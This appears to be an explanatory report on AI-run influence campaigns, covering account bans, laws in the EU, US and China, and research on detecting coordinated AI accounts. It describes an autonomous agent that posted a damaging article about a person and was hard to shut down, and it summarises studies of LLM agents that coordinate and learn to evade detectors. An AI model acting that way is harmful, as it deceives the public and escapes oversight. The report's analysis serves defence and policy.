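Shambaugh concluded that "no central actor" could shut such agents down. That is true of the program itself, but this agent depended heavily on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It proposed its changes there, and the link Willison quotes shows that GitHub also hosted its blog. GitHub could therefore have removed the article and suspended the account without knowing who owned the agent. The program would still have been running on the operator's machine and could have started a blog elsewhere.

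Stopping the agent wouldn't have undone the damage either. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article. The news site Ars Technica then published a story about the affair with quotations from him that an AI tool had made up, and had to withdraw it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub not to delete its account because he wanted a public record of events. Platforms can meet both needs by suspending an account and hiding its posts while keeping the evidence.

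### Bans that hit the wrong people

An account involved in an influence operation may not belong to the person running it. Anthropic found criminals posing as resellers of cheap access to Claude, who collected the login details of everyone who signed up. If one of them had used a stolen login to write propaganda, a ban would have locked out the victim. Banning a whole organisation can also hurt bystanders. In two of Anthropic's nine influence cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business. Banning such a firm would also affect its ordinary clients, such as a bakery that relied on it to write posts.

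Hostile people can also try to get others banned. OpenAI's 2024 report covering Stop News includes a case of "abusive reporting", the misuse of complaint systems against someone else's account. A residents' group opposed to the harbour would be an easy target, because thirty real neighbours who share a template look rather like thirty fake ones. Shavit and colleagues leave open how to stop people from using shutdown powers to police harmless uses of agents.

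Suspending an account first and hearing an appeal within a day or two is safer than warning the customer and hearing their side before a ban. By the formula, three days' notice would raise D from 60 to 63 and increase the share of time active by only about 0.2 percentage points. But an operator could spend those days filling a queue of videos or posting until a vote. The customer can't safely be told everything, because a real operator would learn what to hide next time, so the appeal should be reviewed by someone who can see all the evidence and didn't make the original decision.

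Whether a provider can offer appeals to suspended users depends on how accurate its detection is. If it wrongly flags ten honest accounts, a small team can hear all their appeals in a week. If it wrongly flags thousands, its evidence is too weak to justify suspending that many people, even with an appeals process, so it would have to investigate further before acting.

### What a ban achieves when the operator returns

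A ban can still change what a returning campaign produces. Stop News had used unusually many AI-generated pictures, but Viginum found that this use had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. OpenAI saw the same change in the operators' requests. The campaign may not have become less effective, since the operators put more effort into video, but they had to develop a new method and learn more tools.

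Bans can also come early enough to matter. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network before the network had built a real audience. It is hard to prove that the ban made the difference, because many campaigns never find an audience even without interference. Still, accounts take time to become useful, so it makes sense to act while a campaign is small and will leave fewer posts and followers behind.

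Investigators also learn from each attempt. OpenAI recognised Stop News partly because its operators went back to the same brand, and OpenAI's warning about a returning user led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. An operator who wants to avoid being recognised has to abandon familiar names, templates and habits, and may lose followers by doing so.

The people who pay for a campaign can hire someone else. Viginum concluded that the marketing company behind Stop News was probably a subcontractor of African Initiative, a Moscow-based news agency that it believed Russian intelligence directed. Viginum, the EU's diplomatic service and the British Foreign Office jointly published a report on the agency, according to EEAS's *African initiative* (2025). NewsDay's *UK sanctions Russia’s African Initiative* reports that Britain has also imposed sanctions on the agency, a penalty that no AI provider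 or platform could impose by closing accounts.

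## What do legal and company bans achieve?

A contractor who loses an AI account can open another, but will find it harder to get around a fine or a frozen bank account. The main rules in the EU, the United States and China each cover part of what the harbour contractor does.

| Rule | Who must obey it | What it requires | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Companies that sell or use AI systems | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
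| EU disclosure rules | Companies that sell or use AI systems | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI; label deepfakes and some published text | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU high-risk rules | Companies that sell or use AI meant to influence votes | Keep logs, manage risks and have people oversee the system | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
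| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsors, agencies and publishers | Label advertisements, name the sponsor, and turn away most foreign sponsors for three months before a vote | October 2025 | 6% of annual income or turnover |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People doing political work in the US for a foreign client | Register with the Justice Department and label the material | 1938 | Five years in prison |
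| US robocall rules | Callers | Get consent before using an artificial voice | 1991; confirmed for AI voices in February 2024 | Fines and damages for each call |
| California's bot law | People who run automated accounts | Do not hide the automation to deceive people about a purchase or a vote | July 2019 | Civil penalties |
| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms in China | Put visible labels and hidden markers on AI content | September 2025 | Penalties under other Chinese laws |

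### What counts as manipulation in the EU

The first three rules are part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its ban on manipulation (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques used "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove what the contractor intended, which helps when the campaign is designed to hide its purpose.

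The other conditions are harder to meet. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold. The contractor's use of an AI system satisfies the first. The second requires a forbidden technique such as deception, and an agent posing as a retired teacher probably qualifies.

The third condition is that the technique substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators would normally judge this by how an average member of the target group would react. Thirty false neighbours could mislead a resident about local opinion but leave them fully able to weigh the arguments for and against a harbour. The guidelines also exclude "lawful persuasion" from the ban.

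The contractor would probably escape the ban because the fourth condition requires significant harm. The guidelines mainly cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a vote against a harbour is not obviously any of these. That condition would be met if the agent incited residents to attack dockworkers or talked them into selling their homes for far less than they were worth. The Commission also wants the ban read narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises the guidelines for having no direct focus on elections and no concrete examples.

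Under the guidelines on the ban, AI providers should also build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and exclude forbidden uses in their terms, but they don't have to monitor everything their customers do. The ban still applies to companies that release a model under an open-source licence.

The maximum fine depends on the size of the offender. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the limit for a large company is the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small one it is whichever is lower. A contractor with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000 for manipulation and €60,000 for breaking the disclosure rules. If the shipping company pays the contractor €200,000 for the campaign, either maximum fine would be less than the fee. The shipping company, with a turnover of €1 billion, could be fined up to €70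 million for manipulation, but regulators would first have to show that it was legally responsible for how the contractor used the system.

### Labels, and the exception for edited text

The EU's disclosure rules fit an AI-run persona much better, because nobody has to prove harm. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 people must be told when they are interacting with an AI, including an agent or an avatar. A neighbour who gets a reply from the retired teacher should therefore learn that no person wrote it. Deepfakes need a visible label and a machine-readable mark. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add the marks if their generators were already on the market.

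The Act exempts AI-generated text on matters of public interest from labeling if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A contractor who reads every post before it appears could try to use this exemption, although taking editorial responsibility is difficult for someone trying to stay hidden. California's bot law has a similar gap because it defines a bot as an account where practically none of the posts or actions come from a person. An account whose posts a person approves may not count as a bot, so a dishonest company could use human approval to avoid a label.

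### Logs that the law does not yet require

The AI Act requires action logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, these include AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum". The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly.

In the examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a chatbot that talks to voters to win them over to a candidate or policy is high-risk, but a generator that drafts slogans for a party to review and distribute is not. The harbour agent would probably be high-risk because it talks to residents to change their votes. Using it openly would still be legal if the companies involved kept logs and met the other requirements.

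EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* welcomes the breadth of the Commission's draft guidelines, which apply the same test whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group uses the system. But it finds their treatment of general-purpose chatbots unclear. A chatbot that refuses to give voting advice falls outside the category, while one without such safeguards may fall inside it. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

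The 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Even after those dates, a contractor running a covert campaign is unlikely to come forward for an assessment. The duties could still help a prosecutor, because it is much easier to prove that a company failed to keep a log than that its posts changed a vote.

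### Who paid for the message?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on political advertising, comes closer to addressing the problem with the harbour campaign, which is that a company is secretly paying for it. Most of the regulation applies from 10 October 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/900* (2024). Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising* says it covers public relations firms, influencers and data brokers as well as advertising agencies. The contractor would have to name the shipping company as the sponsor, but a fisherman could still post his own opinion because, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out, the regulation does not cover views expressed in a personal capacity.

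In the three months before a vote, including a local referendum, agencies may work only for sponsors who declare that they meet certain conditions, such as being an EU citizen, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force*. A sponsor can lie, but investigators can check the written declaration against company records and payments.

Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU around the time the regulation took effect, saying it was unworkable. Their withdrawal deprived honest groups, such as residents' associations, of a cheap way to reach voters, but did not affect networks of fake accounts that buy no advertisements.

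None of these rules makes coordination between agents an offence. Mako (2026), in *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move*, criticises European law for focusing on platform compliance and individual pieces of content when the new danger is a network of agents that can plan and adapt. He wants the EU's centre for democratic resilience to run a permanent team that tests such networks by playing the attacker.

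Mako is right that the law has no category for coordinated agents, but the disclosure rules do apply to each of the thirty fake residents. The Commission's guidelines also let regulators consider cumulative effects when deciding whether harm is significant. A regulator would still have to build a case from thirty separate failures to disclose or prove manipulation, and both require first discovering that the accounts belong together.

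### American and Chinese rules

The Foreign Agents Registration Act was passed in 1938 to counter Nazi propaganda. It requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign client to register and label what they distribute, but it does not restrict what they can say. Enforcement depends heavily on the administration in office. In February 2025, the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. A public relations firm that secretly posts for a foreign ministry might now face only civil action.

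California's bot law applies only when someone uses an automated account to intentionally mislead people about its artificial identity, with the purpose of deceiving them to sell something or influence an election. An account that is disclosed as automated does not break this law, whatever opinions it posts. More than two dozen states have gone further with laws on election deepfakes, which target misleading pictures, recordings and videos of candidates. Some ban this material close to an election, and others require a label.

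China's measures put more of the work on companies. An AI service must add a visible label and hide a marker in the file's metadata, and platforms must look for the marker and warn users about content that is, or may be, AI-generated. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the service must then keep a log of the request for at least six months. Nobody may remove or forge a label. These rules would help trace a campaign inside China, but would do little about Chinese contractors who use ChatGPT to write comments for Americans on X, because neither service is available to the public in China.

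### From a fake Biden call to a $6 million fine

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for one of Biden's challengers, Dean Phillips, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with AI. Phillips's campaign said it had not known about the calls. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party leader who was not involved.

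Investigators traced the calls back from one phone company to the next. By 6 February, the state's attorney general had publicly named a Texas company that had sent them. Two days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, confirmed that the law on artificial voices covered those generated by AI.

In May, the FCC proposed fines and New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed in August to pay $1 million. It had given the calls the highest level of caller authentication without properly checking that the customer had a right to use the number. In September, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller's number. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party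 had not approved it. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge.

The process took eight months to reach a fine and seventeen to reach a verdict, but the vote came two days after the calls, so it could not have protected that primary. It may have protected later ones by showing consultants tempted to copy Kramer that investigators can find the caller and that the FCC will fine him. The financial penalties rested on ordinary facts about a phone number, while the charges about misleading voters failed.

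In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of fake X accounts run from Russia, many of them posing as Americans. It said that an editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised the development of the AI software that created the accounts, and that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, had led the operation. American authorities seized two web domains that the operators had used to register accounts. They also obtained warrants to search 968 accounts, and X suspended those still on its platform. The department announced no arrests.

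American sanctions still made it illegal for the FSB to use domains from an American company, which gave the US government grounds to seize the domains without catching anyone. But the people responsible kept their jobs and their freedom, and they could buy domains elsewhere.

### Company rules and the Iranian operations

AI providers set their own bans through usage policies and lists of countries they do not serve. They usually punish violations by closing the account, which requires no trial but imposes no fine on the operator.

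The policies differ over ordinary politics. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids all political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a similar rule in September 2025 and now concentrates on deception, election disruption and voter targeting. An honest residents' association that asks for a leaflet against the harbour breaks only OpenAI's policy, while the contractor breaks both. Anthropic's version is probably fairer, and also easier to enforce because investigators have fewer violations by honest people to sort through.

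Country blocks are simpler, but a state institution can easily get around one. The three Iranian operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026, under the label GTG-34001, did so with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. All three worked in or for official propaganda bodies: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, whose cultural attachés work abroad; a propaganda office running a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory.

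They used Claude to help write operating manuals and official planning documents, including plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader, and to help build systems of personas and databases of targets. One user described the attachés' role as "not to be the narrator, but the director", meaning that the message should seem to come from someone else.

The Mashhad office had a content factory named Manjanegh ("Catapult"), where dozens of activists rewrote the security services' public reports in the voices of personas with no visible link to the services. It paid to promote the rewritten material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. During the war of 2026, the Bina user attributed false claims to American research institutes, including RAND and Brookings. The operations produced material in six languages, with plans for twenty. Some of it attacked the Bahá'í, a religious minority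 that Iran persecutes. Anthropic placed the activity in Category Three of the Breakout Scale.

These users evidently needed little more than a subscription and a phone number to get round the block. The block did give Anthropic a simple reason to close the accounts, because a customer who says he is working at a seminary in Mashhad has broken the rule whatever he is writing. But an Iranian student or dissident must also use a VPN to reach Claude, and can be banned for the same reason.

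### Do bans fail because the worst offenders are states?

Sceptics argue that bans catch amateurs but not the most capable operators, because a government won't punish its own propagandists. The four accounts that Anthropic linked to Russian state media in case GTG-24015 support this view.

One belonged to the former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. He turned Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets then repeated the stories, so a single claim seemed to have several independent sources. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, he also spread fabricated claims about the president, Maia Sandu.

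A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and for a Telegram channel presented as independent. Another user, employed by a state-owned broadcaster, turned material from Russian newswires, the foreign intelligence service and the defence ministry into captions and voiceovers, at least one of which aired. In one of the state-media cases, Claude marked claims as unverified and the user told it to remove the warnings.

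Deceiving foreign audiences was part of these people's jobs, so a Russian court is unlikely to fine them for it. The EU banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in the EU in March 2022, but enforcement has been patchy. Research by Ukraine's Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, cited by the Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake, found that sanctioned Russian channels on Telegram were only partly blocked, and some not at all, while copies ran freely under other names.

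The argument is weaker for influence operations in general. Of the nine that Anthropic described in September 2026, four were run by or for states: the Iranian and Russian state-media cases, the Russian operation in the Central African Republic and the one directed by the UAE. The other five involved a French advertising agency, an Istanbul technology company, a Kenyan operator, one man in Bangladesh and an exiled opposition movement. Anthropic chose cases it found interesting, so the proportions may not be typical, but a law that reached only private offenders would still cover many operations.

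A law can reach an offender like the French agency LKM Company, which has an address, a bank account and ordinary customers who might leave. Its fake news sites took whichever political side suited the paying client, and sometimes published opposite versions of the same story for different audiences. When LKM registered the sites in mid-2025, the EU's ban on manipulation already applied, but the political advertising regulation and the disclosure rules did not. A French company that did the same today would have to name the sponsors of any paid political messages it published for a European audience, or risk a fine.

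BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company, is harder for European regulators to reach, but laws can also bind its customers. It tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator while running fake accounts aimed at Malaysians. Anthropic found no evidence that it won the contract. A procurement rule barring governments from buying from such firms would remove a wealthy group of customers without requiring arrests in Turkey.

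States also rely on people and companies abroad. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly channelling almost $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid well-known commentators to make political videos. The two Russians remained out of reach, but YouTube took down the company's channel and the company soon closed. Sanctions work similarly because a bank in London or New York must refuse a sanctioned client's payment even if the client is safe in Moscow. An operator can find another bank or a local front, but each replacement costs money and adds someone who might reveal the operation.

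Nobody knows how many campaigns the law prevents. Small firms face only small fines, so any deterrence probably comes mostly from other consequences, such as losing customers, being cut off by a bank or facing a criminal investigation.

### Free speech

American courts have been wary of laws that let officials decide which political statements are misleading. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1995 that the constitution protects anonymous political pamphlets, overturning a $100 fine against Margaret McIntyre. Ohio had fined her for leaving her name off leaflets she handed out against a school tax in 1988, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A resident who opposes the harbour under an invented name because she works for the port has much the same claim to protection.

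California's deepfake laws failed in court. In 2024, the state banned many deceptive AI pictures and recordings of candidates for 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. The judge also rejected a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such material, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

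The robocall rules have held up better in court. In 2020, political consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban on automated calls to mobile phones. The court instead removed an exception for government debt collectors and kept the ban. The ban applies equally to calls for and against the harbour, so no official has to judge the message. Courts are also more willing to accept limits on foreign money. In a case that the Supreme Court affirmed in 2012, judges upheld the federal ban on election spending by most foreigners, but noted that it left foreigners free to argue about issues. The ban would probably not cover the Chinese comments about electricity bills.

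These rulings suggest that a democratic government can more safely punish people for using a false caller number, hiding a paid sponsor or running a bot that claims to be human than for making a false claim about a harbour. Even these rules can be abused, and the wording of a disclosure law matters less where the courts won't restrain the people enforcing it. Russia's 2012 law on "foreign agents" began as a registration requirement for organisations with foreign funding, and the government has since used it against journalists and human rights groups.

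### When a democracy runs the campaign

Some analysts want democracies to use the same tools. In *Channeling Augustus*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yayboke argues that the United States focuses too much on defence. He wants teams of AI agents to map what people in closed countries such as China, Russia and Iran read online, work out whom to address and when, and generate suitable messages. He would bar their use on Americans, require human control at several points, and prohibit content that encourages harm to civilians. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he has both expertise and a professional interest in the question.

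His point about timing and audience is consistent with the evidence that most campaigns are limited by distribution. Parts of the plan, such as finding out what people read, involve no deception, and a government can broadcast openly under its own name. Posing as local citizens would make the plan an influence operation like any other.

The guardrails would also have to work in secret operations, where they are hardest to check. In 2024, Reuters revealed that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against a Chinese vaccine when few other vaccines were available in the Philippines. That campaign targeted a foreign population, and people were in charge of it throughout.

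Existing law would not necessarily prevent this from happening again. The AI Act's exemption for national security extends to its ban on manipulation, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, so a European intelligence service could lawfully use techniques for which a private company could be fined €35 million. AI providers would then have to decide whether their own rules against fake personas apply to friendly governments. If they make an exception, they will find it harder to persuade other countries that they ban Iranian or Russian accounts for deception rather than allegiance.

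## Can platforms detect coordinated AI accounts?

A regulator cannot fine the harbour contractor for running thirty undisclosed AI personas until someone discovers that the accounts are linked. The platform has the best chance of discovering this. The contractor may use several AI models to write the posts, but the personas all need to reach the same voters, and if they do so on one platform, that platform has a record of all of them.

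*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out that studying accounts one at a time can hide the connection between them. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) give the example of Twitter accounts that change their names. It is normal for one account to do this, but when a group of accounts take turns using the same names, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

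### From traces to clusters

The method that Pacheco and colleagues use to find such groups has four steps:

1. **Choose traces.** Investigators guess what the accounts might be doing, such as promoting a website, and collect the evidence this would leave. Traces include shared links, posting times, wording, reposts and profile details. Investigators leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
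2. **Measure similarity.** Software scores each pair of accounts by the traces they have in common. A trace that is popular with everyone counts for less.
3. **Keep the strongest connections.** In two of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the top 0.5%.
4. **Inspect the clusters.** The accounts that are still connected form groups, and a person reads their posts to find out what they are doing.

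Suppose four accounts in the harbour town each share five links in a week, including the local newspaper's report on the harbour. The retired teacher and the fisherman, both fake, have three other links in common. A real nurse and a real shopkeeper have one other link in common, to a petition. One common measure of similarity, the Jaccard coefficient, is

similarity = links that both accounts shared ÷ links that either account shared.

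| Pair | All links | Without the newspaper report |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and fisherman | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| Nurse and shopkeeper | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 | 1 ÷ 7 = 0.14 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11 | 0 ÷ 8 = 0 |

Leaving out the newspaper report removes connections that exist only because half the town read the same story. If the platform keeps only pairs that score above 0.5, the teacher and the fisherman are the one pair left.

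Their overlap could still be luck. If 100 other links about the harbour were circulating and everyone picked four at random, about one pair of people in 10,000 would have at least three in common. But a town with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs, so roughly 5,000 of them would match this closely by chance. Real neighbours also don't choose at random, since friends read the same things. One matching pair is therefore weak evidence of coordination. Thirty accounts that share the same three links are much harder to explain by luck, although they could belong to a residents' group that agreed to share them.

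### When wording and timing vary

An AI agent can easily reword a message for every persona. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much this weakens detection. The researchers took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels, collected during the 2025 wars in Gaza and Iran, and added fictional channels with posts written by a language model. The campaigns spread invented rumours, none of which the researchers posted on Telegram. Because they created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels a detector should find.

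The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Trace | When the campaign leaves it | When the campaign varies its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meaning worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, but it was much less useful when the campaign pushed its message less often. Even with a score of 0.87, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found no campaign channels among them.

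Some traces are harder to avoid because the campaign depends on them. The harbour personas all need to reach the same voters, councillors and reporters. If the shipping company decides that house prices are a better argument than lorry noise, many of the personas will switch to it in the same week. They may also share infrastructure, such as servers or a supplier of accounts. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), describes a method that looks for days when unusually many accounts were created.

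Reactions to the same events are weaker evidence of coordination. Thirty accounts that become active whenever the council mentions the harbour may be fake, but real opponents will respond to the same announcements. In early tests, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that large news channels looked more coordinated than the campaign because they were covering the same war. The researchers had to adjust for how much each channel published.

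### Ten campaigners and a hashtag

AI agents can leave traces of coordination even if nobody tells them how to coordinate. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network similar to X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaigners who had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of these 40 agents leaned towards the campaign's politics and half leaned against.

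The researchers varied what the campaigners knew. In one condition, the campaigners knew only their goal. In another, they also knew their teammates' names. In the most organised condition, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent condensed into a shared plan. The researchers ran three 50-round simulations of each condition.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Ordinary agents |
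|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' reposts that came from teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of posts, from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted, from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Original posts on the network with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% | – |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Agents coordinated almost as much when they knew who their teammates were as when they held regular meetings. They copied and reposted what had worked for their teammates. A real campaign might therefore have no series of orders for investigators to find. In this simulation, however, each agent's instructions listed its teammates, and a provider hosting the model could have read that list.

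The results are also mildly encouraging for platforms, because the campaigners' reposts overlapped about three times as much as those of ordinary agents. But nobody had told the campaigners to hide, and it isn't surprising that ten copies of one model with the same job sounded alike. The simulation was small and involved only one hashtag. When the campaigners coordinated better, they got more reposts but not more comments or a wider range of followers.

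The ordinary users were language models too, so the simulation is weak evidence of how real people would respond. It may also be a poor place to test detectors. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis moved their campaigns into a simulated version of Telegram, every detector failed, including the one that compared meaning. The typical simulated channel resembled other simulated channels about 40 times as much as a real channel resembled other real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out.

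### Detectors against accounts that adapt

Detectors usually learn from campaigns that platforms have already removed. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested how well such detectors recognise new campaigns, using 20 campaigns that Twitter disclosed between 2018 and 2021. The study used an accuracy score called F1, which penalises both missed accounts and false alarms; a perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 in these tests. Detectors that used the text of posts, the way posts spread, or both scored 0.84 to 0.92 on the country or group they had trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on a different one.

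Tian and Rizoiu created simulated accounts that learned to avoid detection by changing the emotion, type and timing of their posts. They trained a new detector against these accounts, starting with the easiest to catch.

| Detector | Adaptive accounts missed | Real users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 12 old campaigns | 43% | 12% |
| Trained against adaptive accounts | 15% | 10% |

This is a big improvement, but a platform still couldn't safely use the new detector to ban accounts automatically. At these rates, it would catch about 25 of the 30 fake residents and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the town's 10,000 real users. On campaigns by unfamiliar actors, the new detector scored 0.81, barely ahead of the 0.79 scored by IOHunter, an existing detector that combines text with connections between accounts. Connections between accounts seem to carry over to new campaigns better than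 the style of individual posts does.

Hiding can also make a campaign less effective. Simulated accounts that tried only to attract reactions tended towards rapid, emotional retweeting, which had exposed many of the old campaigns. As they trained, an ordinary detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92. However, accounts that learned to attract reactions before they learned to hide kept much of that ability.

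Users can help platforms detect bots, although most are poor at it by themselves. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment with 80 adaptive bots on a purpose-built social network. The organisers recruited 225 people, of whom 86 took an active part. Participants aged 35 or over had an F1 score of 0.57 at spotting bots, compared with 0.34 for younger ones. Combining people's reports with AI detectors worked better than either alone, so a button for reporting suspicious accounts is useful even if many reports are wrong.

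High accuracy can also be misleading. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes a search for puppet accounts among 174,458 AI agents on one platform. The search flagged 66% of them using four signals, and a manual check of 200 flagged accounts found that 94% were puppets. If that rate held for all the flagged accounts, the search wrongly flagged about 6,900 agents. Almost all the flags came from very rapid posting or repeated text, which a single account can produce without coordinating with others. The test for groups posting within a few seconds of each other flagged only 27 agents.

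### Did AI write it?

Even reliable detection of AI-written text wouldn't show whether a campaign is covert. A real fisherman whose first language is Portuguese might ask a chatbot to tidy up his complaint about the harbour. Schroeder and colleagues note that openly used AI could help people who lack time or fluency take part in politics. Dark Clark, by contrast, relied on human staff for much of its published research. Platforms can't tell from the text alone who controls the accounts or who is paying.

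Evidence of automation has the same weakness. Pacheco and colleagues ran a bot detector on the coordinated accounts in three of their case studies, and in two of them most accounts looked human. Mannocci and colleagues point out that some bots are openly labeled as bots, while a person can run a fake account by hand.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis write that text detectors are also unreliable on short social media posts in several languages. A large sample from one model is easier to recognise. A classifier that compared output from their simulated Telegram with real messages scored 0.97 on the same scale as their campaign detectors. But a platform often has only a few sentences from each account and doesn't know which model to look for. If many more honest users let AI write their posts, real discussions could also become more alike, which would make comparing the meaning of posts less effective.

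### Real movements coordinate too

Real residents who post from a shared template leave the same traces as fake ones. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones.

Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags before the 2018 American midterm elections. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, which had all used an app that sent President Trump messages about gun control. A smaller group was promoting candidates endorsed by an animal welfare organisation. In their study of images from the Hong Kong protests, the method found groups on both sides. The accounts had coordinated in each case, but the method couldn't show whether they had deceived anyone.

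False alarms may also fall mainly on one political side. To catch 80% of the channels in the quietest Telegram campaign, the detector that compared meaning had to flag 17% of ordinary channels. It flagged 27% of those aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. During the war between Israel and Iran, a detector that compared words instead flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so their percentages are rough. Channels that repeat the same news agencies or official sources are the most likely to look like a campaign.

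Detectors can also flag ordinary accounts that repeat a campaign's message. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels retold a campaign's story, and detectors then flagged many of them. Neighbours who believe the retired teacher and repeat her argument could be flagged too. AI assistants with unrelated owners might also look coordinated, since *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that agents can develop shared conventions just by interacting.

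A platform should treat similarity between accounts as a reason to investigate, and remove accounts only when it has evidence that they are fake or have hidden who controls them. Sign-up records and payments are better evidence of either than another measure of similar wording. Mannocci and colleagues found that studies had measured inauthenticity almost entirely by looking for automation. They suggest also checking whether a profile is believable and whether the person behaves consistently across platforms.

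### Outside researchers and their data

Outsiders need data to find campaigns that a platform has missed and to check whether it is removing real movements. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously and submit to public audits, partly because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also propose an AI Influence Observatory to pool evidence. But data has become harder to obtain. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. The campaign data that Tian and Rizoiu used ends in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

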